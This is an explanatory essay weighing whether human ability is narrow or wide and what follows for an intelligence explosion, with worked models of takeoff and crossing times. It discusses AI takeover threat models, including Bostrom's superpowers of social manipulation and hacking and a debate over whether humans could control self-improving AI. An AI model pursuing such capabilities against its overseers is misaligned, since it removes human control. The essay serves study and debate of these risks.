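# Whether Human Technical Capability Is Narrow or Open-Ended, and What It Implies for an Intelligence Explosion

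## What is an intelligence explosion, and what has human ability to do with it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which in turn helps build even better AI, so that machines soon far surpass human ability. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement. The expected result is superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual domains. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and researchers disagree about whether one could happen and how fast it would be.

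Human ability enters the debate in two ways. It is the usual measure of when an intelligence explosion would begin and how far it had gone. It is also a source of evidence, because people have been improving their means of solving problems for thousands of years with brains that have hardly changed. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) uses two terms to distinguish this growing ability from the capacity of the brain itself. "Intelligence" is an individual's cognitive capacity, taken here to mean capacity without aids. "Techne" is the wider ability to solve problems with the help of tools, stored knowledge, training and organisations. A person who writes down a telephone number instead of memorising it is relying on techne rather than intelligence. "Human-level AI" commonly means AI that performs about as well as people across most intellectual tasks, but this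 doesn't specify which people or what tools they can use.

The question is relevant in 2026 because AI laboratories report that their systems do a growing share of the laboratories' research. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that can accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. He reached it by stages. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that a machine would probably cross from being the intellectual inferior of a man to being his superior once it could do its own programming. Eight years later, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that people could set a machine that was "good enough" to design a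 better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version that later writers quote is that of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
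3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition measures the machine against humans, and the rest of the argument relies on that comparison. In one respect the definition is stricter than the argument requires, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would serve just as well for the third step. In another respect it may be too weak, because it compares the machine with one person at a time. Making computers takes laboratories, chip factories and supply chains, and a machine cleverer than any single engineer is not necessarily better at it than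 a firm with thousands of engineers and all their equipment.

Good also answered an objection about human ability. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can produce human brains far more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this. He was guessing that going from an ordinary mind to one beyond the cleverest person takes relatively little extra engineering effort, and much of the later dispute is about whether that guess is right. Good also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about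 the timing, but that does not refute the steps of his argument.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a machine that can design a better one might make it only slightly better, or take a long time to do so. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10 points better on some scale, that successor builds one 5 points better, and each later gain is again half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Ruling this out requires something like the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes as the key issue. The thesis holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

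Yudkowsky restates the problem with a number borrowed from nuclear physics, though he disclaims any argument by analogy. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. Below 1 the reaction dies away; above 1 it grows. Applied loosely to AI, *k* is the return on putting cognitive gains back into further cognitive gains. He describes three positions:

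- With *k* below 1 there is a "fizzle". Most problems demand exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so self-improvement soon peters out.
- With *k* slightly above 1 there is a "combustion". AI adds to a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially, and growth speeds up by degrees.
- With *k* well above 1, and with returns that arrive quickly, there is an explosion.

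The combustion case distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers running scanned copies of human brains can do skilled work, and concluded that it would double in size within months. But as Yudkowsky points out, nothing in the model is smarter than an existing human.

Yudkowsky defines self-improvement broadly, to include an AI that rewrites its own code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory, or earns money to rent more server time. In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, the last two are gains in techne. A machine could therefore improve "itself" much as people have, by getting better equipment, and its speed would depend partly on how quickly the world could supply that equipment.

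### Bostrom's formula and his two baselines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question of speed its best-known form. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so a system that improves less for a given effort has higher recalcitrance. Bostrom says the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its quantities.

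The formula, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, predicts an explosion only when combined with a claim about how research effort *O* and recalcitrance *R* change as intelligence *I* rises. If human researchers supply constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises by an equal amount every year. If the machine does the research instead, with effort proportional to its own intelligence (*O* = *cI* for some constant *c*) and recalcitrance still constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. But if each gain also makes the next one harder, so that *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and intelligence again rises by an equal amount every year.

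Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is fairly high on the routes that improve people. Better diet has steeply diminishing returns once the worst deficiencies are gone, and genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on his chapter, reports that he also thinks it is high for organisations, because the world spends vast effort on running them better and becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. For machines he expects low recalcitrance around the human level, since a project could buy far more hardware, or a system that had just learned to read well could take in the whole internet. A commenter on the post asked why a machine would reach human level without already having used such resources. This is a good objection, and current practice supports it, since developers train language models on a large part of the internet's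 text from the start.

Bostrom measures machine progress against two levels of human capability. His "human baseline" is the capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. His "civilisation baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The transition to superintelligence, which he calls a takeoff, begins when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends when it attains "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the civilisation baseline. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable.

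Two features of this scale matter for the role of human ability. First, the human baseline includes tools, which makes it a level of techne. Bostrom's baseline is a typical adult who is well equipped, whereas Good's "any man however clever" is the best individual, with no mention of equipment. A machine might pass either mark first. Second, Bostrom fixes both baselines at about 2014. This makes graphing easier, but people who work alongside a machine, or compete with it, will have the tools of their own day.

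Bostrom places a "crossover" between the start and end of a takeoff, beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. The post *Superintelligence 6* uses a small calculation to show how far off that point can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This kind of feedback already exists but is very weak. It would become strong only if the product did most of what the staff need done, which for an AI company would mean most of AI research. *Superintelligence 6* describes Bostrom's argument as unconvincing. A comment beneath the post gives one reason for doubt: a promising project will surely attract attention and money, but it is a much larger claim that the project will come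 to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs to improve.

### Four questions in one

When someone calls human ability narrow, or open-ended, the words can refer to at least four different things.

Claims that human ability is narrow or wide can refer to how far people differ from each other. The human range is the distance between weak and outstanding performance on a stated measure. Good's remark about doubling the cost depends on this range. If ordinary and brilliant people are close together on the scale of possible minds, a machine that has just matched ordinary people will soon surpass brilliant ones. If the range is wide, there would be a long period in which machines outdo some people but not others.

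They can also refer to how fast human ability grows. Growth in techne raises the level a machine has to pass, but it also gives better tools to the people building it. It is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

A ceiling is a level of ability that cannot be passed, and it may apply to every system or only to some. Noughts and crosses has a ceiling for every system, because an attentive child can play it perfectly and no superintelligence will do better. A limit set by the size of the human skull would apply only to people and would leave machines plenty of room to exceed it.

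Finally, comparing machines with humans requires a human baseline, which could be an unaided person, a person with a computer, a research laboratory or a whole civilisation. The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. To take over the improvement of AI, a machine has to do what AI researchers do with all their equipment, and we learn little about whether it can do this by comparing it with one unaided person taking an exam.

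Writers who agree on the facts can still reach different conclusions if they are asking different questions. Yudkowsky's case for an explosion is that people gained from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so a machine that can do both should improve much faster than they did. Jebari and Lundborg start from the same contrast between stable brains and growing techne, but conclude that a transition to machines with superior techne would more likely be prolonged.

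The answers can differ even for the same person. A mathematician, for example, might first work alone, without even paper. According to Bostrom, human working memory holds no more than four or five chunks of information at a time, and Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. Measured by working memory, people differ little, their capacity barely grows from one century to the next, and the ceiling is low.

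Now suppose she has a computer. In 1946 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested to Good that a mathematician might use one as "rough paper", with the machine supplying speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the human supplying imagination. A computer may take an afternoon to check many millions of cases, which would take more than a lifetime by hand. The amount of such work she can do now grows as fast as computers improve. Whether the computer narrows the gap between her and a weaker colleague depends on the task. In pure calculation the gap closes, because they run the same program and get the same answer. But the gap may widen when the task is to judge what is worth calculating, because the better judge gains more from every run.

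In a research community, a mathematician's colleagues find her mistakes, bring in results from fields she has never studied, and carry on after she retires. No one person's memory or lifespan limits what the community can prove, and its knowledge can keep growing even if its members become no more talented. If the community's knowledge has a limit, it must come from mathematics itself or from how well people can divide the work and follow each other's results.

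A machine that equals a single mathematician may still fall far short of the mathematical community. The obvious way to close the gap is to copy the machine. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that regularly pool their memories, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. But in the fizzle scenario in Yudkowsky's report, engineers build an AI at the level of the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann, and it does much less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of such machines achieve only logarithmically more than one, and nobody finds them worth the cost of building.

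## Why might improving human techne make an explosion less likely?

Good compared his machine with one clever person, but much of what people can do today depends on equipment and organisations that no single person could replace. Jebari and Lundborg use this fact to argue against an intelligence explosion. Their target is Bostrom's claim that superintelligent machines would be a major existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The abstract of their paper makes five claims:

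1. The cognitive capacity of individual people has changed little over historical time.
2. Human techne has improved considerably over the same period.
3. Techne varies more from one individual to another than intelligence does.
4. If machine techne were to surpass human techne, the transition would therefore probably be prolonged rather than explosive.
5. Constraints of this kind imply that human organisations could control AI.

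The paper recommends working on strategies to control AI instead of strategies that assume nobody can control it. The abstract does not explain how the third claim leads to the fourth, or the fourth to the fifth, so the reasoning given here for those steps is a reconstruction.

If the first two claims are right, most of the growth in human power came from outside the brain. A machine that reasoned better than any person would still lack the equipment and organisation behind that power unless it could get hold of them.

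The third claim matters because it implies that there is no single "human level" for a machine to pass. Suppose two equally intelligent people are trying to diagnose a child's fever. One lives in a village without a clinic. The other is a doctor in a large hospital, with blood tests, scanners, clinical trial results and colleagues in every specialty, and so has far more techne. A machine might diagnose fevers better than the villager many years before it could do better than the hospital, and during those years the best-equipped people would still be ahead of it. Whether people differ more in techne than in intelligence is an empirical question.

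### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The distinction also reveals an ambiguity in the argument for an explosion. In a later paper, *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg restate the argument so that self-improvement ends in a machine whose intelligence far exceeds that of any human or human organisation. They define "intelligence" here as "the ability to change the world in order to attain one's goals". That ability depends on tools, money and helpers as well as on reasoning, so by the definitions in their 2018 paper it is techne.

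An argument therefore switches meanings if it starts with a machine of greater cognitive capacity and ends with one more effective than a whole organisation. To fill the gap, its defenders have to show either that better reasoning would soon bring the machine better equipment, or that the machine would have that equipment from the start.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a related distinction from the psychologist Ackerman, between intelligence as process (how efficiently someone reasons) and intelligence as knowledge (what they know about a subject). A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Techne is broader than either because it also includes what is in libraries and laboratories.

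In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues similarly from how engineers design machines. Human ingenuity is only one component of a large system of advanced tools. Computer programs make calculations that no human could, and engineers in almost every field now use them to design new tools. Superhuman abilities thus already help build further superhuman abilities, and so far the result has been continued growth without an abrupt explosion. Vinding cites an example from the writer Ramez Naam, who describes the chip maker Intel as a kind of self-improving superintelligence.

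The Intel example is good evidence that superhuman performance on parts of a job does not by itself cause an explosion, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines did the whole job. Intel's engineers still do the work that its software cannot, and this limits how fast the whole job gets done. People who expect an explosion expect that limit to disappear when machines can do the engineers' work too.

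### Does a wide range make the crossing slow?

The crossing time is how long AI takes to go from the bottom to the top of the human range on a task. Jebari and Lundborg's fourth claim implies that a wide range makes this time long. Whether that is true depends on how the speed of progress changes as AI crosses the range.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that the most capable person on some task is 10 times as capable as the least capable, and that AI capability doubles every 4 months. AI then takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), or about 13 months, to go from the bottom of the human range to the top. If the top is 1,000 times the bottom, AI takes about 10 doublings, or 40 months. The second range is 100 times as wide, but AI takes only about three times as long to cross it, because steady doubling covers equal ratios in equal times.

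Now suppose that each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last: 4 months, then 3.2, then 2.56 and so on. After *n* doublings the total time is

20 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) months.

This total never reaches 20 months, however large *n* becomes. AI crosses the narrower range in about 10 months and the wider one in about 18. If each doubling instead takes 20 per cent longer than the last, the total is 20 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) months, which has no upper limit.

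| Top of range ÷ bottom | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 20% less time than the last | Each takes 20% more time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 40 months | 18 months | 103 months |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 80 months | just under 20 months | about 61 years |

A wide range delays the machine for a long time if progress slows down and for a fair amount of time if it is steady. If progress accelerates as in the fourth column, the delay is less than two years even when the top of the range is a million times the bottom.

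*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes an older model with the same pattern. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined digital researchers who develop faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would prevent infinitely many doublings, but the model could still hold over a very wide range of capability before it failed.

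The general rule comes from calculus. If *A* is capability and *f*(*A*) is the speed at which it grows, Forethought gives the time needed to climb from one level to another as

crossing time = ∫ d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), taken from the bottom of the range to the top.

When speed is proportional to capability, *f*(*A*) = *kA*, the time needed to cross the range is the natural logarithm of (top ÷ bottom), divided by *k*, so a wide enough range can make it arbitrarily long. Economists often use the more flexible form *f*(*A*) = *kA*ʳ. If *r* is above 1, the time stays finite even if the top is infinitely high, which is why the fourth column of the table has a limit. The 20 per cent speed-up in that column corresponds to an *r* of about 1.32, and the 20 per cent slowdown in the last column to about 0.74. A fairly small change in *r* therefore matters more than a thousandfold change in the width of the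 range.

This is a serious problem for inferring a slow transition from a wide range, because the two sides disagree about whether growth will accelerate. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, describes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow "at a rapidly accelerating rate". The width of the human range is not evidence for or against that claim, so anyone who concludes that the transition will be slow needs a separate argument that growth will not accelerate.

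In the hypothesis as Thorstad describes it, machines also end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. Most of that climb lies above the top of the human range, and a wide human range can lengthen only the part inside it. A machine could take ten years to get from the villager's level to the hospital's and then go much further in a single year. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) rightly separates how much more capable than people AI could become from how easily it could get there.

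### A minimum time for each improvement

One objection to the accelerating case is that researchers cannot shorten every step indefinitely. Training a model or making a new chip takes time even when the design is ready. Forethought calls the time from one AI system to an improved successor the "generation time". If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period, and capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

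Using the same illustrative numbers, suppose each generation doubles capability and takes 20 per cent less time than the last, until generation times reach a minimum of one month. The first seven doublings take about 16 months, and every later one takes a month. AI then crosses the 1,000-fold range in about 19 months and the millionfold range in about 29. The width of the range matters again, but each further doubling of it adds only one month to the crossing.

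A minimum generation time does not rule out acceleration, because the improvements themselves can get bigger. Suppose every generation takes four months, but the first makes the system 2 times as capable, the second 4 times, the third 8 times and the fourth 16 times. The system would be 1,024 times as capable after 16 months, whereas steady doubling would take 40 months to get there. Forethought regards faster-than-exponential growth without a vertical asymptote as the default once a model includes separate generations. So a minimum generation time prevents the asymptote, but it does not make the crossing slow by ordinary standards.

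### A rising human level

The most direct way human progress could make an explosion less likely is by raising the level machines must reach while they are catching up. Suppose the best-equipped people start out 1,000 times as capable as the machine and double their capability every two years, while the machine doubles its capability every four months. The machine then needs about 48 months to catch up, compared with about 40 if people did not improve. If people doubled their capability every eight months, the machine would need about 80 months, and if they doubled it every four months, the machine would never catch up.

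This protection also depends on the machine's progress being steady. If each of the machine's doublings takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, people who double their own capability every two years delay the crossing by only about ten days.

Human techne could rise much faster if people used the machines as tools. A chemist with an AI system can do at least as much as the system alone, provided she knows when to rely on it. Machine techne would overtake hers only when her contribution added nothing or got in the way. This is probably the strongest argument for Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion, because human and machine ability would rise together. But AI researchers can use the same systems to build the next ones sooner.

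### What "wider" means

The example assumes that "1,000 times as capable" has a definite meaning. Forethought points out that researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, and that even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide what number to give each rank.

Chess has the same difficulty. Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are the logarithm of a more basic measure based on the odds that one player beats another. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, so their progress is linear in Elo but exponential in odds. By the usual convention, a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a gap of 1,200 points is a 1,000-fold difference on the odds scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect when a program overtakes the champion.

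The third claim, that techne varies more than intelligence, therefore requires measuring both in a common unit. Otherwise, "more variance" could just reflect how someone chose to number the scale. One possible unit is the time people take to finish the same piece of work. Researchers could measure it first without aids and then with each person's usual aids, and compare the spreads.

### Tools that already exist

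Even with an agreed unit for techne, a machine may easily cross a range that is wide among people. People differ in techne partly because they differ in schooling, money and access to institutions. These differences may not limit a machine. Its developers can give it a calculator, a library of scientific papers and programming tools on its first day, and do the same for every copy. It can use these tools without repeating the work that led to them.

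Suppose that the 1,000-fold range in the example consists of a 10-fold difference in skill and a 100-fold difference in equipment. If the machine can use all the equipment at once, only the 10-fold difference remains, and with steady doubling the machine crosses it in 13 months instead of 40. If it can use only enough of the equipment for a 10-fold gain, a 100-fold difference remains and the crossing takes about 27 months. The total width is the same in both cases, so the difference in crossing time comes from how much of the techne the machine can take over immediately.

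Some techne is much easier to hand over than other kinds. A developer can copy software and written knowledge in seconds, but a laboratory has a limited number of instruments and its experiments take time to run. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* identifies experimental verification as a bottleneck and derives a limit on how much intelligence alone can speed things up. For example, suppose a project takes people ten months, with eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks instantly would still need two months. It would be five times as fast as the people it replaces, and more intelligence would speed up the project further only if it reduced the amount of experiment needed.

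Because existing tools are also available to people, a machine that adopts them catches up with its human competitors but does not automatically move ahead of them. This weakens the argument that the crossing must be slow, but it does not show that an explosion would follow.

### Skill at AI research alone

A machine might not need to cross most of the human range. Good's argument requires only skill at designing machines, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, makes the same point about the argument there. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would speed up a takeoff: intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system excellent at the first could begin to improve itself while still poor at persuading people or running a business. The critique concludes that the difficulty of getting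 better at the particular tasks needed for self-improvement will limit any explosion.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad also faults Chalmers for equating intelligence with the ability to design systems. If the two are distinct, a machine could be superb at designing AI without being generally intelligent, which would make an explosion easier to start. But a machine could also become more intelligent without becoming a better designer, which would break the loop that Good described.

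Jebari and Lundborg accept that a machine can be superhuman in one area and useless elsewhere. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, they describe the chess program AlphaZero as superintelligent with regard to its goal of winning positions on a chessboard, though a cat is far more general. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, objects that by this standard a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. This is a fair criticism of how they use the word, but we can still imagine a program that is better than every human at AI research and at little else.

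Jebari and Lundborg could answer that capability in AI research also varies widely. A student with a laptop can build far less than a leading laboratory with thousands of chips, even if the student is as clever as anyone there. But a laboratory that wants its AI to do research will give it access to those chips. That decision closes the gap in equipment, and the remaining gap is in research skill.

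How much of the techne argument survives depends on which loop the machine is trying to speed up. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three:

- A software explosion comes from better algorithms, and the owners of AI chips and algorithms would hold most of the power.
- An AI-technology explosion also involves the semiconductor supply chain, which runs through countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.
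- A full-stack explosion draws on the wider industrial base.

Jebari and Lundborg's argument is strongest against a full-stack explosion, because a machine can't get a chip factory overnight just by reasoning better, and weakest against a software explosion, because the owner already has most of the equipment the machine needs.

A machine that was good only at AI research would also test the fifth claim, that human organisations could control AI. In their later paper, Jebari and Lundborg argue that a specialised machine cannot turn itself into a general agent, one able to act in many different kinds of situation. They use "desire" for any disposition to bring something about, with or without feelings. They reason that an agent can derive new desires only from those it already has, and that a desire about chess positions leads only to more desires about chess positions. They conclude that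 it is feasible to monitor and guide AI development.

The *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* answers that training can also create desires. A program that learns the video game StarCraft begins with no desires and acquires a desire to win because an optimiser adjusts its parameters. Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influences of this kind, such as a human programmer. But an AI that did AI research would be the outside influence on the systems it trained, so it could build a general agent while remaining a specialist.

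## How far apart are the least and the most able people?

Estimates of the gap between the least and the most able people range from about 2:1 to 100,000:1, and much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. The gap matters to both sides of the debate. Jebari and Lundborg infer from a wide range of techne that the transition will be slow, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the human range of intelligence is tiny.

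### The case for a narrow range

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a horizontal line. He puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein near the left end, in that order, with the last two close together, and leaves the rest of the line for minds greater than any human's. He argues that people usually place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale because they only deal socially with other humans.

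He puts them so close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are probably minor "engine tweaks". Their brains differ from each other much less than either differs from a chimpanzee's. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes what this could mean for AI in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

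The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky thought the far end of the line belonged to things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He admits that he got the idea from science fiction and that fiction is not evidence.

Readers raised better objections in discussing the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. One pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same argument would put the mouse next to Einstein. Yudkowsky doesn't give the measure he needs of how much two brains differ in design. Another reader, Anna Salamon, noted that the line could stand for the effort needed to design a mind or for what the mind can accomplish. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is clearly much larger than the gap between two humans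 in design effort, because it took far longer to evolve, but this is less clear for accomplishment. Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied, accepting the distinction but doubting that the two scales would look very different. He also warned against measures that humans have chosen to flatter Einstein, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity.

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised some of the most widely used intelligence tests, tried to measure this range directly in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He collected about ninety studies of human traits, each with between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. He imagined lining up 1,000 people in order and divided the measurement of the 999th by that of the 2nd, leaving out the two most extreme cases. The ratios listed in William Stephenson's review of the book include 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for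 the high jump, 2.30 for IQ, 2.44 for body weight, 2.50 for card sorting and 3.81 for a hard learning task. Wechsler had earlier suggested that the largest possible ratio was the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.718.

Stephenson admired the work but doubted that the result held for mental abilities. About 400 applicants a year sat an intelligence test at University College London, and he put their extreme scores at 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He also explained that an examiner could raise the ratio by setting more questions and allowing more time. The weakest candidates rarely finished a question in the time allowed, while the strongest answered 400 or more in two hours, so a longer exam would put the strongest further ahead. His objection is serious because the ratio then depends on the length of the exam as well as on the people taking it.

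### The case for a wide range

*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that the human range is large compared with the space below it. Its main point is that on most tasks, people perform at every level from complete incapacity to the world's best. Performance can differ widely even among people good enough to enter a field. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Programmers reportedly differ tenfold in productivity, though others dispute this.

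AI Impacts also notes that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. It counts this as a fairly wide range, but Wechsler found a similar ratio for the high jump and took it as a sign that people differ little. The disagreement is about what to compare the range with. AI Impacts compares it with the distance from zero to the best human performance, while Yudkowsky compares it with the distance from the best human performance to the best possible mind. The same range could be large by the first standard and tiny by the second.

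The best-known evidence for large differences comes from science. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, published a study of how many papers and patents researchers in large laboratories produced. AI Impacts cites him as finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, but his abstract gives a larger figure of at least fifty times.

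Shockley suggested that such differences could come from several modest advantages multiplied together. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, lists the eight hurdles he thought a researcher had to clear:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing adequately
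6. learning from criticism
7. submitting the paper to a journal
8. persisting with the changes the journal asks for

If *p*₁ to *p*₈ are a researcher's chances of clearing each of the eight hurdles, their output is proportional to *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at every hurdle therefore produces about 25.6 (1.5⁸) times as much as the average researcher. A researcher with almost no chance of clearing one of the hurdles publishes almost nothing.

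This model can reconcile Wechsler's small ratios with Shockley's large ones. If one researcher is twice as good as another at each of the eight hurdles, her output is 2⁸ = 256 times as large. Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than other very able people, but that this slight advantage leads to vastly greater output. The model does not imply that ratios of 256 are common, since someone twice as good at one step is often no better at the next.

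The physicist Clarence Zener found that fewer factors were enough. His *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968) assumes that output is the product of *n* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. Each factor then averages half its maximum, so the most productive researcher possible has 2ⁿ times the average output. At Los Alamos, 161 researchers published 258 papers in four years, an average of 1.6 each, and more than a third published none. Three factors give a maximum of 8 × 1.6, or about 13 papers, and Zener's three-factor curve closely matches the observed distribution. He reports that all of Shockley's publication data are consistent with three factors.

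Zener liked to think that the three were curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, but we can't tell what they are from a good fit to the curve. The fit does show that extreme productivity may have an upper limit. Many researchers describe productivity as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve and has no upper limit. Others prefer a power law, or Pareto distribution, in which very large values are more common. Zener (1970) reported that data on 1,539 American clinical chemists fitted his bounded model better than either. He also found that the model needed a higher *n* for more varied groups.

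Later researchers have not settled which distribution is right. According to *Leaky Pipelines*, people who claim to have found a power law often fail to check whether a log-normal curve would fit just as well. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds that the data often cannot distinguish between the two distributions. It recommends asking instead what share of total output comes from the top 10 per cent or the top 1 per cent.

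In many ordinary jobs, the top 10 per cent of workers produce about a quarter of the output, which makes them about three times as productive, on average, as the rest. On Zener's three-factor curve, the top 10 per cent of researchers would write about 38 per cent of the papers. Company founders differ far more. In a sample from the start-up investor Y Combinator, about 1 per cent of founders held 80 per cent of the total equity, on average nearly 400 times as much each as the others.

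These are differences in results, which can be much larger than the differences between the people who produce them. A lottery makes a few people rich although every ticket had the same chance. A scientist whose early paper attracts attention may find it easier to get money and collaborators for the next one. 80,000 Hours concludes that differences in future output are probably smaller than past results suggest, but still large in some fields. The clearest evidence is again from science. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after researchers allow for luck.

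A small difference in skill can also have a large effect when a task has many steps. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A worker who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the project in about 0.6 per cent of attempts, and one who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes it in about 37 per cent. The second worker succeeds about 62 times as often, despite being only about 1.04 times as likely to get any single step right.

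Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought the width of the range depends on the kind of thinking. One commenter at Overcoming Bias argued that nearly everyone learns a language, understands other people's motives and predicts how objects will move, but that people differ enormously in slow, conscious reasoning. Alexander considers a similar explanation. A brain that solves hard physics problems to catch a ball may still struggle to multiply two-digit numbers, because it has to do arithmetic indirectly with equipment that evolved for other purposes. He compares this to owning a powerful computer but only being able to use it to build a slow calculator inside a video game. But he notes a problem with this explanation: people also seem to vary widely at driving, which relies on vision and movement.

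### Broken machines and better designs

Even if human brains are nearly identical, engineers might not easily be able to turn a mediocre AI into a brilliant one. The main reason comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the cleverest people might have the same brain design as everyone else, but better copies of it, with fewer faults.

She asks readers to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. Designing a slow one with a broken fuel tank takes nearly as much work as designing a fast one. Repairing it might take an afternoon, whereas getting from the first working car to a rocket car might take two centuries. An inventor whose own car is slightly slower than the slowest rocket car could therefore be wrong to expect to catch up with the fastest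 soon after passing the slowest.

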